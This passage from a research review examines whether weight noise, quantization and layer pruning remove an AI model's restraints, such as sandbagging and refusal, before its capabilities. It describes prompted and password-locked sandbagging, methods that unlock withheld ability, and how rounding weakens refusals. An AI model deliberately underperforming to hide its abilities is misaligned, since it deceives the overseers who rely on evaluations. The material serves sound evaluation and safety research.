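Two falling curves are hard to compare, because the result depends on the scoring method, the credit for guessing and the thresholds. A rising score avoids most of these problems. Let *A(d)* be the share of problems that a model with damage *d* could solve if it tried, and *W(d)* the share of those that it withholds. Its score is then

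*S(d)* = *A(d)* × (1 − *W(d)*)

If damage cannot increase *A*, the score can rise only if *W* falls, which means the withholding has weakened. Apart from lucky guesses, the score is also a lower bound on the remaining ability, because a model cannot get more problems right than it can solve.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it tries and 20% when it sandbags, so it withholds three quarters of what it could solve. With noise added, the sandbagging model scores 60%. Its ability must still be at least 60%, a retention of at least 0.75. It can be withholding at most a quarter of what it could solve (1 − 60/80), so the retention of its restraint is at most 0.33. One test gives both bounds. Gibberish, which can look like lost restraint in a test of refusal, counts as a wrong answer here.

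The argument assumes that damage does not create ability, but noise can sometimes appear to do so. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise with σ = 0.001 to healthy Qwen2.5 models and found that some noisy copies beat the original on particular reasoning tasks. This happened more often in larger models. These copies tended to get worse at other tasks, and part of the gain came from better formatting. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reproduces the gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random bias to the output scores from which the model picks each word. Noise may therefore mostly tip the model towards answers it was already close to giving, which requires no new skill in the weights.

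A small rise is weak evidence of a withheld ability, since a model that isn't withholding anything can show one too. The rise needs to be well above that of a control model after an equally thorough search. Most of the ratios for prompted sandbagging meet this standard easily, but Llama-3-8B's 1.18 on WMDP is weak evidence because the control reached 1.07.

### Back to chance

A model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score below chance on a multiple-choice test. Noise that scrambled its choices would raise its score without bringing back any knowledge.

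The most striking result, Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29, is also the most vulnerable to this objection. The ratio could mean a rise from 9% to 93%, or from 2.4% to 25%, the guessing rate. The prompt for the Phi-3 models asked them to get the vast majority of questions wrong, so scores far below chance are plausible. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were told to get about three quarters wrong, which is about what guessing would produce, so a return to chance would hardly change their scores if they obeyed.

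A drift towards random guessing is a less likely explanation for other results. GSM8K requires the model to write a number, so random answers would score almost zero, yet noise raised the scores of every sandbagging model tested on it. Tice and colleagues also told Llama-3-8B to get at most *x*% of ARC questions right, varying only the number. The model adjusted its score to the target, up to a ceiling of about 75%. Noise raised the score by more than 10% for every target below 70. At a target of 50 or 60, the model starts well above the guessing rate, so a drift towards chance would have lowered its score.

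Models prompted to underperform may not be avoiding the right answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to underperform on questions with ten options. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still about twice the guessing rate. The model had shifted towards a few positions, choosing option E about half the time. It scored 72.1% when the options were rotated to put the right answer at E, and 4.3% when the right answer was at A. In an earlier pilot, Cacioli tested twelve combinations of model and subject and found none that scored significantly below chance.

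### Broken obedience

Noise might also restore the score just by stopping the model from following its prompt, and this is probably roughly what happens in prompted sandbagging. The result still shows that the model stopped obeying the prompt while it could still do the arithmetic, but it would be less interesting if noise destroyed obedience in general.

The instruction to underperform is apparently more fragile than most, because noise can bring back a withheld ability without seeming to break instruction following in general. The prompts that included an instruction to fail also specified how to format answers, and a noisy copy with a high score presumably still followed that format. In their experiments with weight noise, Badkur and Dak found that instruction following outlasted mathematical ability.

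One reason may be that failing on purpose is harder than simply answering. Tice, Kreer and colleagues, in *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, an early workshop abstract, suggested that underperformance adds a layer of complexity and so may be less stable. The Mistral Large case fits this explanation well. To sandbag, the model had to notice the developer's note, work out what it implied and act on it while also handling the question. Noise may have disrupted this reasoning, and so removed the restraint, before it impaired the easier skill of answering.

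If so, the result does not support the idea that restraints fail first because a model learns them last. It also suggests the order of failure would change on harder tests. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on advanced programming tasks, where the ability being tested is more fragile.

### Locks learned in training

Password locks are a better comparison with refusal because the model learned them in training and isn't following an instruction that it could disobey. The evidence that restraint fails first is much weaker for these locks.

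Tice and colleagues tested only two locked models, and both improved. The ratio of 5.00 for DeepSeek Math is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.67. Because a locked model can start from a very low score, a fivefold improvement can also be a small absolute gain, such as a rise from 2% to 10%.

Roger (2025), who also co-authored the final NeurIPS paper, had less success in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, which added noise to the activations instead of the weights. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes, noise helped a lot if the model answered at once but only moderately if it reasoned step by step. Noise did not improve a password-locked mathematics model when the model always chose its most probable next word. When it sampled words in proportion to their probability, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small gain. With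 the password, the same model kept most of its ability until the noise became large. Both the ability and the lock survived moderate noise, and Roger found no amount of noise that reliably removed one and spared the other.

The largest test of trained sandbagging is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. The team used two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. They first confirmed that their form of noise roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag. On the locked models, the average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well.

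That comparison makes the method look somewhat worse than it is. One of the models scored 75% on a reasoning test when locked and 90% with the password, so even a complete recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. The best noisy copies reached 1.25 on that test. But noise also raised the scores of unlocked models, often by nearly as much.

Taylor and colleagues found a reason for this. The further a model had fallen below the original Llama, the higher its improvement ratio tended to be (correlation 0.74), and the pattern was similar with and without the password. Their fine-tuning had accidentally lowered some scores, and noise partly undid that damage too. A rising score can therefore show that something was holding the model back, but not that it was a restraint.

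In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tried noise on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and it failed on every one. The difference from the two locked models that did improve may come from how each team trained the locks or how widely it searched for helpful noise.

The withheld ability evidently remains in the model. Le and colleagues recovered nearly all of it by setting a few internal signals to the values they take when the model is trying. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) separates a signal that tracks whether to underperform from the rest of the model's internal state, which carries the answer. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), disabling selected components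 restored the withheld ability and largely preserved the model's accuracy when it answered honestly.

All three interventions target the suppression, whereas random noise affects the whole network. A restraint can be separate from the ability it hides and still be just as hard to break by accident as that ability. Le and colleagues found that one lock works like a switch, with accuracy staying at the locked level until an internal signal passes a threshold. Random noise may seldom push that signal past the threshold before it ruins the rest of the network.

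### An instruction is easier to break than a refusal

The strongest results therefore come from instructions and incentives in the prompt, whose effect is weak or easily removed even in undamaged models. In Cacioli's experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction to underperform, each losing less than 3 points of accuracy. Mistral Large stopped sandbagging when Tice and colleagues deleted one phrase from its system prompt, a reminder that its answers were being monitored.

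Refusal is sturdier than prompted sandbagging. It comes from thousands of training examples and works without any instruction in the prompt. The noise levels also suggest that it is sturdier. Prompted sandbagging on MMLU weakened most at σ = 0.0004 in Mistral-7B and at σ = 0.0012 in Llama-3-8B, while Chen and colleagues found that noise up to σ = 0.001 did not affect Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. This comparison is rough because the models differ. A direct test would add the same noise to one model in both cases and measure whether it stops sandbagging at a level where it still refuses.

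## Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, is routine, unlike adding random noise. Kadadekar describes it as part of the default way to run language models on local or low-cost hardware, so if it tends to weaken refusals first, that would already affect models in wide use.

### A small example of rounding

In the simplest version of quantization, a program takes a block of weights, spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and the largest, and moves each weight to the nearest one. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the operation as

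*Q(x)* = *s* × round((*x* − *z*) / *s*) + *z*

Here *x* is the original weight, *s* is the step between allowed values, and *z* is an offset, in this example the smallest weight in the block. With *b* bits there are 2ᵇ allowed values and 2ᵇ − 1 steps between them.

For example, a block of five weights might run from −0.70 to 0.80. With 4 bits there are 15 steps, so *s* = 1.50/15 = 0.10. The weight 0.26 lies 9.6 steps above the bottom, which rounds to 10, so it becomes −0.70 + 10 × 0.10 = 0.30. The file stores only the number 10 for this weight, plus one *s* and one *z* for the whole block. With 2 bits there are only three steps of 0.50 each, so rounding errors are usually much larger.

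| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 4 bits | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 bits | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A single large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its block. If the last weight were 8.00, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.58, and the second and third weights would both become −0.12. This is why most programs use small blocks.

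Rounding resembles adding a little noise to the weights. If the errors spread evenly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, their standard deviation is *s*/√12. For a block whose weights run from −0.05 to 0.05, that gives about 0.0001 at 8 bits, 0.0009 at 5 bits, 0.0019 at 4 bits, 0.0041 at 3 bits and 0.0096 at 2 bits. In the basin experiments described earlier, random noise of up to 0.001 did not affect the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B, and its coding ability collapsed between 0.004 and 0.006. By this comparison, 5 bits or more should do little harm, 2 bits should ruin the model, and the effect of 3 or 4 bits is uncertain. The comparison is rough because real blocks vary in range and rounding errors are not random.

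### What GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ do differently

Most of the experiments use methods from three families. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Its usual versions round small blocks of weights much as in the example and give extra bits to some of the more sensitive parts of the network. A label such as Q4_K_M means about 4 bits for most weights and more for others. This kind of rounding can be done using only the weights.

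AWQ and GPTQ also measure how the model behaves on a sample of text, called the *calibration data*. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest activations. It scales them up before rounding and scales the matching activations down, so that rounding changes those weights less. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far.

Suppose that two weights from the example, 0.26 and −0.13, always receive the same input, so that together they multiply it by 0.13. Plain rounding turns them into 0.30 and −0.10, which add up to 0.20. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.30, but then subtracts the 0.04 error from the second to cancel it. The second weight becomes −0.17, which rounds to −0.20, and the sum is 0.10, closer to the original 0.13.

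This adjustment depends on the two inputs moving together, which GPTQ estimates from the calibration data. Suppose they do in ordinary text, but harmful requests activate only the second input. Plain rounding would have left that input's weight wrong by 0.03, and GPTQ leaves it wrong by 0.07. GPTQ has then reduced the error on text like the calibration data but increased it on harmful requests. Wee and colleagues, for instance, calibrated on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which would contain few harmful requests or refusals.

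There is good evidence that calibration data can change what a rounded model does well. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger replaced the default calibration text for AWQ with mathematics and science questions. The rounded Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 72% to 74% on a hard mathematics test but fell from 80% to 55% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. This result makes a similar effect on refusal plausible but doesn't show that one exists, because the experiment measured only capabilities.

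### Fifty-one versions of six models

Kadadekar ran the most direct test of whether a rounded model can keep its quality and lose its refusals. The study covers six small models: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. It tests 51 combinations of model and format. Forty use GGUF, at precisions from the highest available down to about 2 bits. Five use AWQ and six use GPTQ, all at 4 bits.

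Kadadekar gave each version ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and writing code, as well as harmful requests. The baseline was the 16-bit version of the same model or, where there was none, the most precise version tested. Nine versions met the rule for a hidden danger, which required quality to stay within 2 points of the baseline and refusal to fall by at least 10 points. A tenth, Mistral 7B at 2 bits, narrowly missed because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

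| Model | Format | Change in quality (BERTScore), points | Change in refusal, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
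| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions are on the list. Of the other four, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality and safety together. The remaining two are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and both passed, judging by the study's count of rejected versions.

Refusal changed little in the GGUF versions with 4 or more bits. According to the language model that judged the answers, the largest change for any of the six models was 2.6 points at 8 bits, 1.8 at 6 bits, and 2.7 at both 5 and 4 bits, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six 4-bit versions after further checks. The largest change grew to 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. This pattern is roughly what the comparison with random noise would predict.

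The AWQ and GPTQ versions use about as many bits as the 4-bit GGUF versions, yet their largest changes, by the same judge's count, were 57 and 51 points. Something other than the number of bits must account for most of the difference between them and the GGUF versions.

### How far the matrix can be trusted

The first doubt is that "quality" here means resemblance to a reference answer, and an answer can resemble the reference closely and still be wrong. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close the two are in meaning, and ROUGE-L, another of the study's measures, is based on the words that both contain in the same order. The study also included MMLU and ARC, which test knowledge, as separate capability checks, but it reports no scores for them. The table above therefore shows that the rounded models still wrote similar text, but not that they could still do difficult work.

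Von Rad and colleagues measured the capabilities of Llama-3.2-3B before and after rounding. The original model scored 62.2% on MMLU and 72.6% on the GSM8K word problems. Their AWQ version scored 60.8% and 68.8%, and their GPTQ version scored 60.5% and 67.5%. If Kadadekar's versions of the same model were about as capable, they lost more than 20 points of refusal and only a few points of ability, which would be a case of restraint failing first. But the two teams made their versions separately, with different software, and nobody measured both refusal and ability on the same files.

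The rise in BERTScore raises a second doubt. Rounding to 4 bits should not make Llama-3.2-1B's answers resemble the references more closely, yet the score rose by 8 points, which suggests that the model was answering in a different style. The software may be the cause. Kadadekar ran the GGUF series through llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ versions through two other programs, and the baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series. Programs can place different system prompts or formatting around the same request, and Peng and colleagues found that the system prompt alone could greatly change Mistral's safety score. Such a difference could change both the style of the answers and the rate of refusal. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why formats with similar numbers of bits gave such different results. Running the unrounded model in the programs used for the AWQ and GPTQ versions would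 test it.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. The main judge, a mid-sized language model called Gemma 3 12B, labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, with no option for nonsense. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed on 89.9% of them, and its labels left all ten versions in the same categories. No human checked the labels. The losses in the table are also larger than the judge's own figures. For GPTQ, the largest loss is 68 points in the table and 51 by the judge's count. By that count, no 3-bit version moved by more than 8.2 points, which would put the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B below the 10-point threshold. The losses under AWQ and GPTQ are large by either count.

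Kadadekar also reports that quality and safety have no stable relationship. The study correlated quality scores with safety scores across each model's series of versions, using 36 pairings of measures. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each of the six models' correlations were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would have the same sign in only one of 32 cases. Chance alone would therefore split about 35 of the 36 pairings. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and bases the argument on the hidden-danger versions.

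### Refusal at 4 bits in other experiments

Earlier results were mixed. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), Hong and colleagues (2024) found that compression could either weaken or strengthen refusal, and that moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Wee and colleagues cite Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) for the finding that rounding can erase trained safety behaviour while perplexity stays low.

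Prosvirnin and colleagues obtained the clearest null result. They tested Gemma 2 9B and three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, on 313 harmful requests. A trained grader scored how much real help each answer gave. They rounded the weights to 8 bits and then to 4 bits with NF4, a format that uses no calibration data and places its allowed values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. At 4 bits, the share of harmful answers did not change in two models and fell by 1 to 2 points in the other two. Refusals rose slightly in all four, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. The models did not start refusing harmless requests more often, so a general increase in caution is not hiding a loss of restraint.

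Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, used the same 4-bit format and described their results as a systematic weakening of safety. They gave six models 100 harmful requests and counted the refusals that disappeared after rounding, which came to between 2% and 10%. They also counted every request whose outcome changed in either direction. If both figures are shares of the same 100 requests, subtracting the first from the second gives the number of requests that a model began to refuse only after rounding.

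| Model, rounded to 4 bits | Outcomes that changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Only one of the six models refused less often overall. Rounding mostly changed which requests a model refused, which matters to a developer who has checked particular requests but is not a general loss of restraint. The scoring was crude because it looked for words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". An answer that gave a warning and then complied would count as a refusal, so some of the increases in refusals may be answers of that kind.

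The result for Llama-3.2-1B is the most informative because the same model's refusal rate fell by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions. If its refusals were simply fragile, the rate should have fallen in the 4-bit NF4 and GGUF versions too. The drop more likely came from AWQ and GPTQ themselves, their calibration data, or how the experimenter ran them.

GPTQ also did worst in the comparison by von Rad and colleagues, who combined several safety tests into one score and expressed it as a percentage of the unrounded model's score. Llama-3.1-8B kept 98% of its safety score under AWQ and 84% under GPTQ, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 93% under AWQ and 87% under GPTQ. Under SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, Llama scored 102% and Qwen 96%.

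Nearly all of the GPTQ loss comes from one component, a test with jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's score on this test fell from 87% to 37%, while its refusal rate on plain harmful requests rose from 87% to 89%. Rounding may have made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks without making it more likely to comply with direct harmful requests. But the jailbreak scores are unreliable. The automatic judge used by von Rad and colleagues agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, and some scores are identical to two decimal places for different models.

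In the same comparison, Llama-3.1-8B kept almost all of its factual knowledge under GPTQ, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 30.2% to 19.8%, a retention of 0.66. Its refusal of plain harmful requests did not fall at all. In Qwen2.5-7B, retention was about 0.96 for both MATH-500 and refusal. Both models therefore retained refusal of plain harmful requests at least as well as advanced mathematics. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, some involving pruning, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04.

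Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who mapped the basins, report some of the largest losses in *Q-resafe*. They rounded Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Their headline result for AWQ on Llama 2 is a rise from 0.3% to 42.4%, but the two figures come from different ways of choosing words. With the same random sampling before and after rounding, the share rises from 25.1% to 42.4%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51. Retention is therefore 0.77 for restraint and 0.98 for conversation, which looks like restraint failing first.

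The 8-bit results complicate this reading. Rounding to 8 bits with AWQ raised the success rate to 39.1%, almost as much as rounding to 4 bits did. If rounding error were responsible, the 8-bit model should have been almost unharmed, because the 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as the 8-bit step, and 8-bit rounding changed refusal by no more than about 3 points in the experiments of Kadadekar and of Prosvirnin and colleagues.

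The same pattern appears in the other three methods, which train the model further while rounding it. When the training data was ordinary conversations, success rates on Llama 2 were 15% to 42% at 8 bits, and going down to 4 bits added less than 2 points for each method, so the extra training is a more likely cause than the rounding. The rates rose much further when the training data included harmful examples, but that is teaching rather than damage in the sense used here.

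Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that rounding alone removes refusal before capabilities. Simple rounding to 4 bits or more mostly leaves refusal intact. Most of the serious losses occur with methods that use calibration data or further training, and some of those losses may come from how the experimenters ran the models.

### Looking for warning signs

If a few rounded models do lose their refusals, a way to spot them with little effort would be useful. Kadadekar looked for warning signs inside 17 versions of the models, comparing the AWQ and GPTQ versions with 16-bit ones.

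The study compared the *refusal direction*, a pattern in the activations that marks requests the model is about to refuse, before and after rounding. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.97 in every rounded version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Either the lost refusals have some other cause, or the measure misses what changed. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a rounded model could keep the direction but produce a much weaker signal along it. Kadadekar leaves measuring the signal's strength to future work.

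Another probe identified the 5% of neurons in each examined layer that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests. Rounding error in these safety-associated neurons was on average 1.39 times as large as in the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). But the ratio was about the same whether or not a version lost its refusals, so it could not predict which versions would fail. Two further probes, which measured the model's uncertainty about its first word and its confidence in general, were no better at predicting this.

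Prosvirnin and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which the internal measures changed but behaviour hardly did. They estimated which words a model was ready to use just before it began to answer. After 4-bit rounding, words that signal compliance became somewhat more prominent on dangerous requests in all three Qwen3 models, which the researchers call the main vulnerability of quantized models. Yet the rounded models refused slightly more often.

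The wording of refusals was a better guide. Intact models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. Kadadekar found that versions with weakened refusal used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals, and built a *Refusal Template Stability Index* from four such features: the share of refusals that use the commonest opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. Each change is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the index is a weighted sum:

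index = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄

Here *φ* is the rescaled change in a feature, and the weight *w* is larger for features that more closely tracked the loss of refusal. Llama-3.2-1B quantized with GPTQ scored 0.43, in the high-risk band. The share of its most common opening fell by 34 points, and its refusals became 68 tokens longer on average.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 compressed versions, including all ten on the list. The best single feature found nine of those ten. Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same versions, so these results probably overstate how well the index would work on new ones. Repeating the calculation with each version left out in turn also caught all ten, but that does not test the choice of features or cutoff. To use the index, someone must also send harmful requests to the compressed model and collect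 its refusals, and they could count those refusals directly instead.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The refusal tests described so far covered models with at most 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. There is some reason to expect larger models to be less affected. Among the Llama models that Li and colleagues rounded to 4 bits, the one with 8 billion weights changed its response to 6 requests, and the one with 1 billion changed its response to 21. The safety basins in the noise experiments were also wider for larger models. But size is not the only factor, since Mistral 7B changed its response to 18 requests.

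Von Rad and colleagues tested capability in models with up to 70 billion weights, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A 70-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 93.0% on GSM8K before rounding and 92.5% after GPTQ, while Qwen3-0.6B fell from 41.3% to 34.2%. They tested safety only in the two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so we can't tell from the larger models whether restraints fail before capabilities.

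Reasoning could shift that order either way. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may accumulate over a long chain of working in mathematics, and the same could happen when a model reasons about whether to refuse. But a longer chain also gives the model more chances to recognize a harmful request. Prosvirnin and colleagues got their null result from Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

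### Patching a model after rounding

Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a repair called *Q-resafe*, which retrains part of a model after its weights have been rounded. It first gives the same prompts to the original and the rounded model. For each prompt, it labels the original's answer as preferred and the rounded model's as dispreferred, so no human has to judge them.

The next step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way of training on such pairs. For each prompt, it reduces the loss

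−log σ(*β* [log(*π*(preferred)/*π*₀(preferred)) − log(*π*(other)/*π*₀(other))])

Here *π* is the probability that the patched model gives to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability that the rounded model gave to it before patching, and *β* sets the strength of the effect. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training changes any probabilities, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with *β* = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

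To protect the model's other abilities, the method changes only the weights that seem to matter most. Each weight's score is its size multiplied by how sensitive the model's error is to changes in that weight. The method updates the highest-scoring weights and periodically recalculates the scores. It then rounds the changes so that the patched model keeps its low-precision format.

On a 4-bit Llama 2, using the patch to update the top 60% of weights lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8% after 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Updating only the top 40% left a success rate of 5.5%, and the top 20% left 13.9%. If refusal depended on a few special weights, updating a much smaller share should have been enough. The model's MT-Bench score also rose from 6.4 to 7.1, higher than before rounding. The patch therefore seems to be general retraining on good answers as much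 as a repair of refusal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried a training-free version for AWQ, keeping the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. The success rate under random sampling was 25.0%, compared with 25.1% for the unrounded model and 42.4% for ordinary AWQ. This is good evidence that errors in particular weights caused the loss only if the protected share was small, and the paper gives 60% as its default. If that default applied here, the average weight took up more than 11 bits (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4), and a model with so little rounding should behave much like the original.

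### Adding refusal to the rounding objective

Wee and colleagues try to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. Standard methods choose rounded weights that keep the network's outputs close to the original's on average, treating all deviations alike. The average error can therefore be small even when the error is large on the few words that determine whether a model refuses.

Their method leaves the original weights fixed and trains a transformation that the program applies before rounding. For a layer with weights *W* and input *X*,

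*WX* = (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*X*)

The matrix *T* and its inverse cancel, so the layer computes the same result unless values are rounded. When they are, the choice of *T* determines where the errors fall.

The method chooses *T* with a loss that compares the rounded model with two others, the finished chat model and the base model from before post-training:

loss = (distance from the chat model) − *α* × (distance from the base model)

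Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of word probabilities differ. The first term covers the 500 words to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. The second covers the 500 words on which the chat and base models differ most. Suppose that after a harmful request the chat model gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.01. That word will be in the second set, and the loss penalizes a rounded model that drifts back towards 0.01. The method relies on differences between the two models that show up in ordinary calibration text, so it needs no harmful prompts.

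Wee and colleagues tested their method in a demanding setting, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's score on SafetyBench fell from 62.6% to 57.5% with the strongest existing method and to 60.1% with theirs. Its average accuracy on eleven general tests fell from 68.0% to about 65% with either method. A version that plain GPTQ had badly damaged scored about 36.5% on both measures, which is roughly what guessing would score. After subtracting 36.5 points from every score, the existing method retained 80% of the original safety score and 91% of general accuracy. The new method retained 90% and 92%, which closed most of the gap between safety and general ability.

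SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer to a question, which is closer to testing its knowledge about safety than whether it refuses. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B, harmful requests also succeeded least often with the new method, out of those compared. The gain on SafetyBench was 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.8 for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Part of the 2.6-point gain may be luck, because the score varied by about a point as the researchers changed the number of words in the second set, and they reported the best setting.

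## Removing whole layers

A language model is a stack of layers, also called blocks. Removing some of them saves memory and lets the model write faster. It deletes the weights in those layers and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas rounding changes every weight a little. In small models, removing layers ruins mathematics and the use of software tools well before it ruins refusal, although refusal also suffers badly.

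### Choosing the layers

Each layer takes in a long list of numbers for each word, computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. If the adjustment is small, the next layer receives almost the same input with or without it. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this into a score for each layer, the *Block Influence*:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output

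Suppose the list has only two numbers, (10, 0). A layer that adds (1, 1) turns it into (11, 1), which points in nearly the same direction, so the cosine similarity is 0.996 and the score is 0.004. A layer that adds (0, 10) produces (10, 10), with a similarity of 0.71 and a score of 0.29. To prune a model, a program runs it on sample text, scores every layer, deletes the lowest-scoring ones and joins the rest.

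Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B this way, and its MMLU score fell only from 55.0 to 52.2. But exam scores can stay nearly the same even when a model is badly damaged. When the researchers removed about 27% of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

Block Influence could also miss layers that matter for refusal. Men and colleagues averaged it over a sample of text from books, where a layer that matters mainly for harmful requests would look dispensable. Where layers are removed may matter as well, since *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) finds refusal concentrated in the middle layers of the models it covers.

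*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that another criterion for choosing layers worked better than cosine similarity when half of Llama-3-8B was removed. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared about 53,000 pruned models and found that the best layers to remove depend on how the model is repaired afterward.

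The usual repair is *healing*, a short round of retraining. The remaining layers had learned to work with the output of layers that are now missing, and healing lets them adjust.

### Six abilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing the layers by Block Influence. Their sample text included some harmful requests. They wanted abilities to be damaged but still measurable, so they removed a different number of layers from each model. Removing four of Llama's sixteen layers had reduced five of its six abilities to the level of guessing, so they removed two instead.

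They tested each model on six abilities before and after pruning:

- function calling, which means picking the right software function and filling in its arguments
- structured output, which means writing data that fits a given template
- instruction following, with IFEval
- mathematics, with GSM8K
- knowledge, with MMLU
- safety, with 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from a set called XSTest

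The table shows how much of its original score each model kept. Only the knowledge and safety scores need a correction for chance, and the table gives safety with and without that correction.

| Retention after pruning | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
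| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge, corrected | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Safety, uncorrected | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Safety, corrected | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Function calling and mathematics collapsed in all four models. Many of the failures were basic. After pruning, only 6% of Llama's answers to the function-calling prompts contained a call that a program could read, and none of Qwen's did.

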